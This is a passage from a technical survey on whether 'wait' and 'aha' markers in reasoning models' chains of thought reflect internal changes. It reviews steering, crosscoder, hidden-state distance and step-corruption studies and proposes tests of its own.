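Some models reconsider their work without using the usual words. Yang and colleagues mention a replication of R1's training by Xie and colleagues, in which the model learned to correct itself in complex ways but never wrote anything like "that's an aha moment". Kou and colleagues looked at 14 models that were trained on reasoning traces and whose base models didn't use "wait". Thirteen of them started using the word, but NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B hardly ever did. It often began sentences with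 "but" or "perhaps" instead, so counting "wait" would understate how often it reconsiders.

During the reinforcement learning that made "wait" more common in OLMo-3, the word's rate peaked at 17.0 per thousand tokens. One of the model's solutions contained 36 "waits", including "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

Part of the growth in reflective text may come from how the training algorithm handles length. Liu and colleagues point out that R1-Zero's algorithm divides each response's reward signal by the response's length. For example, a signal of −0.58 for a wrong answer becomes −0.0029 per token over 200 tokens, but only −0.00029 over 2,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. This could add "waits" to a trace simply by adding text, but it can't explain OLMo-3's rising rate of "waits" per thousand tokens.

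"Wait, 2 is 2/1" certainly looks like a tic. But Kou and colleagues also tested whether markers respond to mistakes. They gave each model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked for a marker such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" in the next two sentences. With $HR$ as the share of faulty beginnings that led to a marker and $FA$ as the share of correct ones that did, they calculated

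$$d'=z(HR)-z(FA),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(HR)+z(FA)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that markers separate errors from correct work better, and a lower $c$ means that the model writes them more readily.

A model can catch more errors just by writing more markers everywhere, without getting better at telling errors from correct steps, which is what $d'$ measures. If it writes a marker after 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps, $d'$ is about 1.1. If those figures rise to 80% and 40%, $d'$ is still about 1.1. Kou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning made OLMo-3's markers more sensitive to errors as well as more frequent, so something inside the model must respond to the errors.

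### Features that raise or lower the probability of "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues searched the hidden state at the last token before "wait" for what makes the model write the word. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, with its base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Few of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state mean anything individually. A crosscoder is a small network that re-expresses the hidden states of two models as combinations of features from one shared list, here 32,768 long. If $a_B$ and $a_R$ are the hidden states of the base and reasoning models at the same token, the crosscoder computes

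$$f=\text{ReLU}(E_Ba_B+E_Ra_R+b),\qquad \hat a_B=D_Bf+d_B,\qquad \hat a_R=D_Rf+d_R.$$

The list $f$ gives the strength of each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the crosscoder's matrices and offsets to reconstruct both hidden states from as few active features as possible. A feature may matter in both models or in only one.

The researchers then scored each feature by its contribution to "wait". Let $M$ be the total probability of the word in all its spellings. The score of feature $j$ is

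$$m_j=M-M(f_j\leftarrow 0),$$

which is how far the probability falls when that feature is set to zero. If "wait" drops from 60% to 45%, the score is 0.15. Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so they used a linear approximation. They averaged the scores over 620 traces, each cut off just before its first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

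The features that made "wait" more likely were often rather dull. Strengthening many of them quickly produced "WaitWait…", and the researchers' best guess is that they directly help produce the word. They help explain how the model writes "wait", but not why it does so at a particular point.

The features that made "wait" less likely had more varied effects. The researchers tested all 100 features by steering the model on a single problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. The model had already found 2, 19 and 79. Strengthening one feature sent it back to its initial approach. Strengthening another made it "remember" a question about the "Goldlerian Numbers", which don't seem to exist, and a third made it repeat that it didn't know. A fourth made it wrap up when strengthened and check for other possibilities when reversed. Three of these four features came from the group that makes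 "wait" less likely.

The paper's main finding is that features that affect the probability of "wait" also affect what kind of reasoning follows, which is a bit different from finding that these states cause the word. A feature that suppresses "wait" can still lead to re-examination, and several of the steered continuations even open with the word.

The steering was also extremely strong. At the highest setting, the researchers added a vector one and a half times as long as the hidden state, so it isn't surprising that some of the text was garbled. In a follow-up on 100 MATH-500 problems, they steered four features for only the first 100 tokens. Three of them lengthened the traces by 21–39% and kept accuracy within three points of the original 81%. The fourth, from the group that promotes "wait", lengthened the traces by 45% and cut accuracy to 61%.

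In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used a broader set of ten words that signal reasoning. They looked for features in the same distilled model that were active around those words, and picked out by hand 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Strengthening one of the uncertainty features raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of only four problems out of 30.

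Their search window ran from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it, so some of the features may respond to a "however" the model has already written rather than help produce it. Troitskii and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the token before "wait".

### What the base model already had

Liu and colleagues found "aha" and "wait" in the output of DeepSeek's base model, but we can't tell from the words whether the model had any corresponding internal state.

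Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested this in the same pair of Llama models. They had both models read 300 of the reasoning model's traces, in which GPT-4o had marked the backtracking. For each model, they averaged the hidden states from shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over the traces as a whole to get a steering direction.

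Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. It worked about as well as the reasoning model's own direction, and the two were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical). Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues concluded that the base model already represents something relevant, and that training on reasoning traces teaches the model to act on it.

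The most effective directions came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The direction from the base model also didn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but". Both results suggest that the relevant state is more abstract than a tendency to write a particular word, and that it can be present before the word appears. This is some evidence against a sudden internal change at the moment the model writes "wait".

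This isn't strong evidence, because sentences that come before backtracking probably differ from other sentences in many ways. For instance, they may be more likely to state an answer, and the averaged direction would include that difference too. The direction also predicted backtracking poorly when the model wasn't steered. It was present through much of the text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and absent in some places where the model backtracked. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several signals that work together.

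Galichin and colleagues, by contrast, report that their reasoning features are absent from the base model. The two findings may be compatible, because Ward and colleagues worked at layer 10 and Galichin and colleagues at layer 19. The base model could have the early signal but lack the later features that turn it into reflective language. Troitskii and colleagues found that many features affecting "wait" are common to both models, which is consistent with this explanation, although they warn that crosscoders sometimes misclassify which features are shared.

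### Low confidence in a proposed answer

Ward and colleagues couldn't say what their direction represents. An obvious candidate is doubt about the current answer, which Cheng and colleagues studied in three other models, each with 32 billion parameters. They collected more than 9,000 traces on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and used a language model to find every sentence where the reasoning model proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped.

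On average, a trace contained about eight proposals. But around 87% of traces proposed only one distinct answer, and repeated it between five and nine times on average, depending on the model. The trace that goes from 12 to 15 is therefore unusual. A more typical one proposes 12, writes "wait", checks, and proposes 12 again. (A model that corrects a mistake before it first states an answer would still count as having only one, so these figures don't mean that 87% of traces contain no corrections.)

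To measure confidence, the researchers cut each trace after a proposal and added, "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They used the probabilities of the digits to calculate an expected rating. They then took up to 100 proposals with high ratings and as many with low ones, and subtracted the average hidden states:

$$v_{\text{conf}}=\frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p\in M^+}h(p)-\frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q\in M^-}h(q).$$

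Here $M^+$ and $M^-$ are the high- and low-confidence proposals, and $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the added sentence.

This procedure doesn't refer to "wait". The researchers then applied the direction at the end of an ordinary proposal, with no question about confidence, and measured how likely the next word was to be "wait", "but", "hmm" or one of four similar words.

| | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill |
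|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking word after an intermediate proposal | 60.6% | 52.2% | 61.8% |
| Backtracking word after the final proposal | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Change in its probability when steered to low confidence | +36 points | +42 points | +40 points |
| Change in its probability when steered to high confidence | −22 points | −22 points | −34 points |

Ward and colleagues noticed that even random noise in the hidden states made "wait" more common, so an increase alone might only show that the model had been disturbed. But pushing the hidden states in the opposite direction makes the word less common, which noise wouldn't explain.

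Cheng and colleagues built a second direction from the difference between final and intermediate proposals. It changed the probability of backtracking about as well as the confidence direction did, but had little effect on the model's stated confidence. For Olmo 3, the words most closely associated with this second direction included "however" and "but", whereas those associated with the confidence direction included "questionable" at one end and "flawless" at the other. Confidence seems to be further upstream, since doubt makes "wait" more likely without much effect in the other direction.

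Models also tend to be more confident later in a trace, so the direction might have encoded only how far along the model was. When the researchers recomputed the direction using high- and low-confidence proposals from similar positions, the new direction had about 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

### More realistic interventions

The pushes in the table were large, each about as long as an average hidden state. Cheng and colleagues then tried smaller pushes over longer stretches of text.

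They let the models continue from intermediate proposals while steering every new token. Steering towards high confidence removed an average of 4.2 later proposals and about 1,300 tokens. Steering towards low confidence added 4.8 proposals and about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, as one would expect if most checks only confirm the same answer.

Lowering the models' confidence did lead to slightly more corrections. On problems that a model had solved in at least one trace, the three models recovered from a wrong proposal in 121 of 744 continuations without steering, and in 136 when steered toward lower confidence. But the steering also made them abandon right answers slightly more often.

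When the researchers steered gently towards high confidence from the start of a trace, responses became 8–20% shorter. Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the drop could be chance. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the average loss in accuracy, but shortened responses by only around half as much.

A further comparison suggests that writing "wait" and re-examining an answer can occur separately. At proposed answers where the model had originally backtracked, one strong push towards confidence cut the probability of a backtracking word by 48–71 percentage points, but the share of continuations that finished reasoning within the next 128 tokens rose by only 10–26 points. Mostly, the model kept reasoning without opening with "wait". Adding a written sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is" followed by the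 answer suppressed the backtracking word less but ended the reasoning more often.

In one of the printed examples, Olmo 3 was looking for the smallest possible size of a set and had arrived at 107. Without steering, it proposed 107 and then wrote that the answer might be smaller because this was an Olympiad problem. When the researchers added a vector to steer it towards confidence from the same point, it wrote that it had been "consistently arriving at 107" and stopped. The trace up to that point was identical, so the model had no more evidence than before. It gave a plausible reason for being sure, but the added vector probably caused the difference. This is only one example, and sampling could also have changed the text, but it resembles the case of Maier's students, who could explain their solutions without mentioning the hint.

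### What can cause the word, and what usually does

Steering shows that a state can produce "wait", but not that the state is the usual cause. Similarly, a loud noise will make most people stop mid-sentence, but most pauses in conversation have other causes.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also have some evidence from models they had not intervened on. They measured how far the hidden state at each proposal already pointed in the confidence direction. A backtracking word was less likely the further the state pointed towards high confidence, with rank correlations of −0.68 for Olmo 3, −0.60 for Qwen3 and −0.46 for R1-Distill. So the hidden state's position along this direction is related to the word in ordinary use too. It was a fairly good predictor of whether the model actually stopped in Olmo 3 and Qwen3 (0.49 and 0.64), but did not predict this at all in R1-Distill (0.00).

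A correlation could still come from a common cause. A more direct test would be to remove only the doubt naturally present before a "wait", without adding confidence, and check whether the model still writes the word. Troitskii and colleagues came closest to this by computing scores that estimate what happens when an already active feature is removed. But those scores are approximations, and every trace in the sample was about to continue with "wait", so they don't measure how the same features behave where the word doesn't appear.

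Even so, "wait" is probably more than a verbal habit in these models. When low confidence makes a model write the word, the word reflects that confidence, even if the check that follows changes nothing. This fits the finding that such markers are rarer in traces where the model is confident throughout.

Low confidence can last for thousands of tokens, though, so it isn't a moment of insight. A model that proposes the answer 12 eight times may doubt it after most of those proposals. If a trace has about seven intermediate proposals and a backtracking word follows more than half of them, the average trace would contain about four such words directly after an answer. Only about one trace in eight ever proposes a different answer, so most of these words can't signal a new one.

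Confidence could also drop suddenly, for example when the model detects a sign error. A "wait" at that point would reflect a real change inside the model. Cheng and colleagues measured confidence only at proposals, so they can't tell whether it dropped suddenly or had been low all along.

### Doubt and realization

"Wait" and "aha" probably need different explanations, since "wait" suggests doubt and "aha" suggests a discovery. DeepSeek's famous line contains both, but the model then starts the problem over, which looks much more like doubt.

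Liu and colleagues give a better example of realization, from DeepSeek's base model. Faced with a long trigonometric sum, the model wrote "Aha! I can use this" and then applied an identity. The phrase introduces an idea about method before the model has proposed any answer to doubt. The model wrote that the next step "looks messy", so the idea may not have been a good one. The confidence direction may not help much in a case like this, because the researchers derived it from proposed answers.

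None of these experiments on internal causes separates realizations from reconsiderations. Troitskii and colleagues scored features only for "wait". Ward and colleagues counted "wait" and "hmm", and the seven backtracking words that Cheng and colleagues used don't include "aha". Galichin and colleagues sorted their features into uncertainty, exploration and reflection, with no group for realization. Boppana and colleagues counted realizations and reconsiderations separately in the text, but they didn't look for different internal causes.

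A first test would require little more than adding a second word list to Cheng and colleagues' method. If "aha" goes with a sudden gain in confidence, steering towards high confidence should make "aha" more likely and "wait" less likely. If "aha" just marks an interruption, as "wait" does, steering towards low confidence should make both more common. However, "aha" may be too rare in many models to measure well.

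## Tracing hidden states across the phrase

Methods that track answer belief miss any insight that leaves the answer unchanged, such as a better way to solve the problem. Comparing hidden states should catch abrupt changes of every kind. Hidden states do jump at some tokens, but nobody seems to have shown that they jump more at "wait" or "aha" than at other words in similar places. Such a jump would also be hard to interpret, because hidden states change a lot for reasons unrelated to insight.

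### The distance between neighbouring tokens

The simplest measure of change is the straight-line distance between the hidden states for two neighbouring tokens. With $h_t^{(l)}$ as the hidden state for token $t$ at layer $l$, this is

$$\delta_t^{(l)}=\|h_t^{(l)}-h_{t-1}^{(l)}\|_2.$$

Each layer has its own series of distances, and a spike at one layer needn't appear at another.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, looked for spikes in three small reasoning models. One was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and DeepSeek had trained the other two, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on R1's outputs. They divided each distance by the length of the previous hidden state to get $S_t$, and counted a spike wherever

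$$S_t>\text{median}(S)+k\cdot\text{MAD}(S).$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how far a typical value lies from the median. They tried values of $k$ from 5 to 13, so a spike had to be far outside the usual variation. They call the points where spikes occur "Cognitive Pivots" and argue that the model's way of reasoning changes there.

To check this, they labelled 151 spikes by hand. They classed 110 (72.8%) as routine steps, such as the start of a calculation, and 41 (27.2%) as signs of trouble, such as self-doubt or the beginning of a loop. At least some spikes occur near markers, since the passages printed around them include "Wait, wait! Wait a second" and "Oh, nice!"

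However, the 151 spikes come from the three spikiest traces for each model, and the traces are from mathematics problems with an odd condition added, which tend to make models repeat the same reasoning. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether distances are larger at markers than at other words. They also didn't label ordinary tokens for comparison, and if about 27% of all the words in those traces belong to passages of doubt, the spikes have no special connection with doubt.

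The thresholds also suggest that some spikes aren't changes of direction. For two hidden states of equal length, $S_t$ is $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) if they are at right angles and 2 if they are exact opposites, which is the maximum. The threshold for Qwen3 was 2.245, so a spike there requires the new hidden state to be at least 25% longer than the previous one. In these models each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard size before using it, so a change in length alone has a limited effect on what the model computes next.

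Lee and colleagues chose to monitor the layer where spikes stood out most in each model. For Qwen3, that was layer 2, near the bottom of the network, where the hidden state probably depends mainly on the word the model has just read. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was layer 13. For the smallest model, whose spikes were much weaker, it was layer 27.

Models don't seem to commit to an answer at spikes either. Stopping the 7-billion-parameter model at spikes where it was confident of its next word reduced its accuracy on the altered mathematics problems from 48.1% to 33.1%. The model had evidently not finished working out the answer. Qwen3's accuracy on the same problems didn't change.

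The researchers also used a subset of spikes to decide when to interrupt the model with a sentence beginning "Wait". They interrupted where the latest movement partly reversed the previous one, with a cosine similarity below −0.2. Such a reversal isn't necessarily dramatic, because the average similarity between consecutive movements would be about −0.5 if each hidden state were unrelated to the one before. The interruptions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 54.6%, a gain of three or four problems out of 52. The published ablations don't include interruptions at random points, so the improvement may have come from the added sentences and not from their timing.

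### Movement over a whole trace

Two studies from May 2026 used similar distances to describe entire traces. Neither tested markers.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, also measured how far the hidden state moves between neighbouring layers while the model processes a single token. They combined the two kinds of movement into one score for the whole trace:

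$$\text{score}=\text{mean}_t\Big(\sum_l w_l(t)\,\delta_t^{(l)}\Big).$$

Here $\delta_t^{(l)}$ is the distance between neighbouring tokens, as before, and the weight $w_l(t)$ is larger for layers that change the hidden state more at that token. Using only the top-weighted layer gave almost identical results on MATH-500, which suggests that nearly all the weight goes to one layer.

Furuya and Tanimura tested five reasoning models and two others, and measured how often a correct trace scored higher than an incorrect one (50% would be chance). On MATH-500, this happened 60–78% of the time for the reasoning models and 54% and 56% for the others. Predicting that shorter traces are correct did about as well, at 63–78% for the reasoning models. But when they compared traces of similar length from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the score still predicted correctness, so it isn't only a measure of length.

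The researchers also varied how much the same model reasoned. On mathematics problems, the score was lowest for the base model, higher for the reasoning-trained model with thinking mode off, and highest with thinking mode on. On GPQA-Diamond, the score was highest with thinking mode off, and turning it on lowered the score to the base model's level, although accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that long stretches of factual recall dilute the average. Even if that's right, a score that falls when a model reasons more isn't a reliable measure of reasoning.

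Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the signal lies mainly in how far the hidden state moves, not in its direction, because similarity in direction often scored below chance. But a score far below chance is still informative, because the prediction can be reversed. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, similarity in direction scored 16–19% for the three Qwen3 models. Reversing the prediction would make it right 81–84% of the time, about the same as the main score.

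The score averages distances over the whole trace, so it can't show what happens at a marker. If the distances at ten "waits" in a 5,000-token trace were twice the usual size, the average would rise by 0.2%.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) studies the shape of the path that hidden states follow. It compares six reasoning models with closely related models that had no reasoning training, on 500 problems in each of coding, mathematics and logic. Its main measure is directness, the distance between the first and last hidden states divided by the total distance travelled.

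Length alone makes a trace less direct. A path of $T$ random steps ends about $\sqrt T$ steps from where it began, so its directness is roughly $1/\sqrt T$, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Harder problems have longer traces, so the model's path looks less direct on them. On the coding problems, the typical correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models was −0.73. After controlling for length, it was +0.41, compared with −0.04 for the other models. The two groups differed much less in mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11, respectively) and hardly at all in logic (+0.26 and +0.24).

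Any comparison between traces with many markers and traces with few would need the same correction, because longer traces have more room for markers.

Gjølbye and colleagues came closest to studying moments within a trace. They cut coding traces into 100-token windows and had language models label the strategy shifts. In five of the seven models tested, directness differed slightly between windows with many shifts and windows with few. A shift could occur with or without a "wait", so this comparison doesn't test markers. They also recorded only every tenth hidden state, so they could easily have missed a jump lasting one or two tokens.

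### Models that write "aha" and models that don't

Yang and colleagues looked for an internal counterpart of "aha" by comparing four models distilled from R1, which often write phrases such as "wait" and "hmm", with four instruction-tuned models of the same sizes, which rarely do. Both groups solved puzzles of adjustable difficulty, in which they had to either work out who was lying or reach a target number using a given set of numbers.

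The researchers took the hidden state at the last token for each puzzle and tested whether puzzles of equal difficulty clustered together. They used the silhouette score,

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is a point's average distance from others in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means tight, separate clusters, and a score near 0 means that the clusters overlap.

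Between the early layers and layer 22, the score rose from −0.010 to 0.010 in the 7-billion-parameter model without "aha" behaviour and fell from 0.007 to −0.045 in its "aha" counterpart. Yang and colleagues concluded that the "aha moment" helps models by "altering their perception of problem difficulty", with easy problems seeming harder and hard ones easier in later layers. But all of these scores are close to zero, so neither model showed much clustering at either depth.

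Even a large difference between the models wouldn't show a sudden change within a trace, because the comparison uses only one hidden state per puzzle and detecting a sudden change requires a series of them. A model could represent difficulty differently from another model at every token while its hidden states changed smoothly throughout. The models in each pair also differ in much more than their use of "aha", because distillation changed their whole way of solving problems. It's also unclear whether the hidden state comes from the last token of the puzzle or the last token of the response. If it comes from the puzzle, the model hadn't yet written anything.

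### Internal activity around the phrase

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence about timing because it follows internal features token by token across a correction. The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic, and the model sometimes broke off with a phrase like "Wait, that's not right". They aligned 146 successful corrections at the start of that phrase and averaged the activity of two groups of features.

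Features associated with backtracking showed little activity while the model was off topic, began to rise before the phrase, and peaked shortly after it started. A second group, associated with self-correction, was active throughout the off-topic text and started to decline before the phrase. So the model's hidden states seem to have contained some sign of the problem well before it wrote "wait", and part of its internal response came afterwards.

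The gradual rise could come from averaging over the 146 corrections. The researchers found the backtracking features by searching for terms such as "apologize" and "mistake", so the later peak may partly be a response to the words of the correction itself, but that can't explain the rise before the phrase. Steering the model off topic also puts it in an unusual state, so ordinary reasoning errors might look different.

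*From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) decodes an R1-style model's hidden state layer by layer at the moment the model produces "Wait". Words such as "but", "however" and "so" become prominent in the middle layers, and "Wait" dominates only in later ones. The model may first represent that some kind of turn is coming and then select the word. But these layers are all computing a single token, so the result doesn't show whether the hidden state was much different one token earlier.

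### Other reasons for a large distance

A model builds each hidden state by starting with a list of numbers for the current word, called its embedding, and adding the output of each layer in turn. If $e_t$ is the embedding and $u_t^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ adds, the change from one token to the next is

$$h_t^{(l)}-h_{t-1}^{(l)}=(e_t-e_{t-1})+\sum_{k=1}^{l}\big(u_t^{(k)}-u_{t-1}^{(k)}\big).$$

The first term depends only on which two words are next to each other, so an unusual word can produce a large distance without any change in the reasoning. Furuya and Tanimura left the embedding layer out of their score for this reason, but the embedding is still part of the sum at every later layer.

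A word can also be distinctive without being surprising. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined the 100 responses with the most "waits" and found that the model gave "wait" an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. A fair comparison would need other words about as common overall and as predictable in context.

Markers often open a new sentence or paragraph, so the preceding token may be a full stop or a line break. The distance between the hidden states at a line break and at "Wait" may reflect the line break more than "Wait". Hidden states will probably also differ a lot after a model finishes some algebra and starts discussing a diagram, even if it planned the change of topic all along.

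The opposite problem is that an important change may barely increase the distance moved. Suppose the hidden state normally moves 100 units per token in directions that don't affect the answer, and at "wait" it also moves 5 units towards the answer 15 and away from 12. The total distance is $\sqrt{100^2+5^2}$, or about 100.1. That increase would be easy to miss, but those 5 units might be enough to change the answer.

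At the top layer, we can say exactly which direction matters for the next word. If 12 and 15 are single tokens, with output weights $w_{12}$ and $w_{15}$, then

$$\log\frac{P(15)}{P(12)}=(w_{15}-w_{12})\cdot\tilde h,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the hidden state after its final rescaling. Movement of $\tilde h$ at right angles to $w_{15}-w_{12}$ has no effect on the choice between the two answers, however large it is. At lower layers it is harder to tell, because later layers may still use the information.

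An experiment by Gjølbye and colleagues shows that a distance-based measure may depend little on a particular kind of information. They removed the directions from which a simple probe could read a coding problem's difficulty. The probe then explained only 1.2% of the variation in difficulty, down from 21.5%, but the correlation between difficulty and directness stayed at 0.483. They take this as evidence that those directions don't cause the pattern, and a separate steering test supports that conclusion. However, the removal test was almost bound to give this result, because the hidden states contain 3,584 numbers and three rounds of removal barely changed the distances.

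### Choosing passages for a better test

A test of the four accounts would have to separate the effect of writing a marker from the effect of changing strategy. The natural design compares four kinds of passage:

| | Strategy shift | No strategy shift |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | "Wait, I can factor this instead." | "Wait, let me check that. Yes, 12." |
| No marker | "I can factor this instead." | "Next, I add the two terms." |

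The passages should match as closely as possible in their position in the trace and in whether they open a paragraph. Suppose the average distance at the opening word is 18 for a marker with a shift, 16 for a marker alone, 12 for a shift alone and 10 for an ordinary sentence. The marker then adds 6 in either case, and the shift adds only 2. Someone who compared only the 18 with the 10 would conclude that "aha" moments involve a big internal change, even though the marker word accounts for 6 of the 8 points of difference.

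Shifts without markers may be hard to find. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro checked 100 responses without cue words by hand and found no shifts, although their models were small. But models can change their answer without a marker. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason entirely in hidden states instead of text. In 32% of cases, such a model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. The models that Kou and colleagues trained to solve problems without "wait" might be a good source of written traces for a similar test.

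### Locating the change

The next step is to find out when the model's approach changes. Researchers could use forced answering at each token near the marker to measure the log-odds between the old and new answers. They could also train a probe to distinguish the old method from the new one, which would detect insights that don't immediately affect the answer.

Cutting the trace at every token wouldn't disturb the measurement. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the text is the only information that persists from one round of generation to the next. A model that rereads the same partial trace will therefore reach essentially the same hidden states.

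With $x_t$ as either measurement, a simple way to describe the change is

$$x_t=a+b\,\min\!\Big(1,\max\!\Big(0,\frac{t-c}{w}\Big)\Big).$$

The measurement stays at $a$ until token $c$, then moves by $b$ over the next $w$ tokens. A change over one or two tokens would be abrupt, and one over 40 would be gradual. The program that fits the curve shouldn't be given the marker's position. It should also process the ordinary sentences, because it will return a value of $c$ even for random noise.

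Some researchers instead model hidden states as switching between a few distinct modes. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues for this approach because the errors of a single smooth model fall into several clusters. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses a similar model with one hidden state per sentence. Such models could detect changes that nobody had labeled, but they assume distinct modes from the start. Sentence-level readings are also too coarse to show whether a change came just before or just after "wait".

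### Replacing the marker

To test whether the word "wait" matters, researchers could cut the trace just before it, insert a neutral word such as "so" or "next" instead, and let the model continue 50 times. They would also need 50 continuations that keep "wait", because sampling alone will change the outcome in some runs. Blocking other markers, such as "hmm", for the next sentence or two would prevent the model from using one of them instead.

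No word is completely neutral, and forcing an unlikely one could disturb the model. Using places where the model gave "wait" and "so" similar probabilities would avoid most of this problem. Which word appears there is random, and the hidden state beforehand is the same either way, so any consistent difference afterwards must come from the word.

Only the trigger account predicts that the model will re-examine its work less often after "so" than after "wait". It also predicts that adding "wait" to an ordinary sentence will make the model re-examine its work more often.

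### Copying hidden states across the marker

The last step is to test whether patching in hidden states from around the marker can make the model take the new approach. No published study appears to have done this, so what follows is a proposal.

The closest work copies hidden states from a run with written reasoning into a run that answers immediately. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) does this at the last token of the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does it for every token of the written reasoning at three late layers and records which states lead to the right answer, including states from traces that ended in a wrong answer. The same procedure could identify the first token whose hidden state carries a new approach, but only if the receiving run were allowed to continue reasoning.

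For the trace that goes from 12 to 15, researchers would create the receiving run by cutting a copy of the trace before both the marker and the measured change. They would copy one hidden state into the final position of this run and let it continue. They would do this with states from three places: a sentence before "wait", the token just before "wait" (whose hidden state produced the word), and the end of the re-examination. They would then count how often the model adopted the particular new approach, such as factoring, compared with unpatched runs.

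| Account | State from a sentence earlier | State that produced the marker | State from the end of the re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | No effect | New approach appears | New approach appears |
| Late report | New approach appears | New approach appears | New approach appears |
| Empty phrase | Same as for an ordinary sentence | Same as for an ordinary sentence | No sudden increase |
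| Trigger | No effect | More re-examination, but not the new approach | New approach appears if the re-examination found one |

Patching in the state from the end of the re-examination mainly checks that patching works, because by then the text has usually spelled out the new approach.

This test would need several controls. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails* replaces successful patches with random ones of the same length to check whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), which uses 32 arithmetic word problems, also copies in activations from a different question. Researchers would also need to patch in a hidden state that produced "wait" in a passage with no strategy shift. Such a state might well make the model write "wait" and start checking, which they could mistake for a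 new idea.

A patch that had no effect would be hard to interpret. Boppana and colleagues found that single tokens in R1 rarely reveal its favoured answer, and a new approach could be similarly spread over many tokens. Researchers could copy a longer stretch of hidden states, but copying every layer's states for all the tokens between the cut and the marker would recreate the original run, and the new approach would then appear whichever account was true. It would make sense to start with one token and widen the patch gradually, comparing it each time with a patch of the same width from an ordinary passage.

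## Whether the steps after the phrase affect the answer

The steps after "wait" could still decide the answer even if nothing changes abruptly at the word itself. A model might write "wait" out of habit and then catch a real mistake, or it might write a check that has no effect. In experiments that alter or replace individual steps, late checks often have almost no effect on the answer, while some earlier doubts and changes of plan affect it a great deal. The text after "wait" seems to matter much more than the word does.

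### Scoring a step by corrupting it

Zhao and colleagues measure a step's influence with the True-Thinking Score. They treat each sentence as a step and corrupt it by changing its numbers by 1, 2 or 3, or by deleting it if it has no numbers. They then stop the model right after the step, add "The final result is" and record the model's confidence in the answer it gave after the complete trace.

If a check only confirms the answer, corrupting the check will change little, even if the model would have relied on it had the earlier steps been wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore run the test twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps corrupted too.

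Let $p_{cs}$ be the model's confidence in its eventual answer, where $c$ stands for the earlier steps and $s$ for the step itself, and each is 1 if intact and 0 if corrupted. The two effects and the score are

$$N=p_{11}-p_{10},\qquad S=p_{01}-p_{00},\qquad \text{TTS}=\tfrac12\big(|N|+|S|\big).$$

$N$ measures how much the model depends on the step when the rest of its working is sound. $S$ measures how much the step can move the model toward the answer when the rest is unreliable. The score ignores the signs of $N$ and $S$ because a step that pushes the model away from its eventual answer also has an effect.

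Suppose the trace that goes from 12 to 15 contains a check, with these invented confidences in 15:

| | Check intact | Check corrupted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps corrupted | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The score is (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155. Testing only with the earlier steps unchanged would have given an effect of 0.01, making this check look almost useless.

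Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and looked especially at steps that score 0.005 or less. On MATH, the source of MATH-500, these made up nearly 60% of the steps from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from NVIDIA's Nemotron3-Super-120B. In AIME traces from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

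Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. Zhao and colleagues sorted the steps with rules based on cues such as "check" and "verify". They report what kinds of steps scored low, but not what share of all self-checks did, which a reader of a trace would want to know.

### What a low score leaves open

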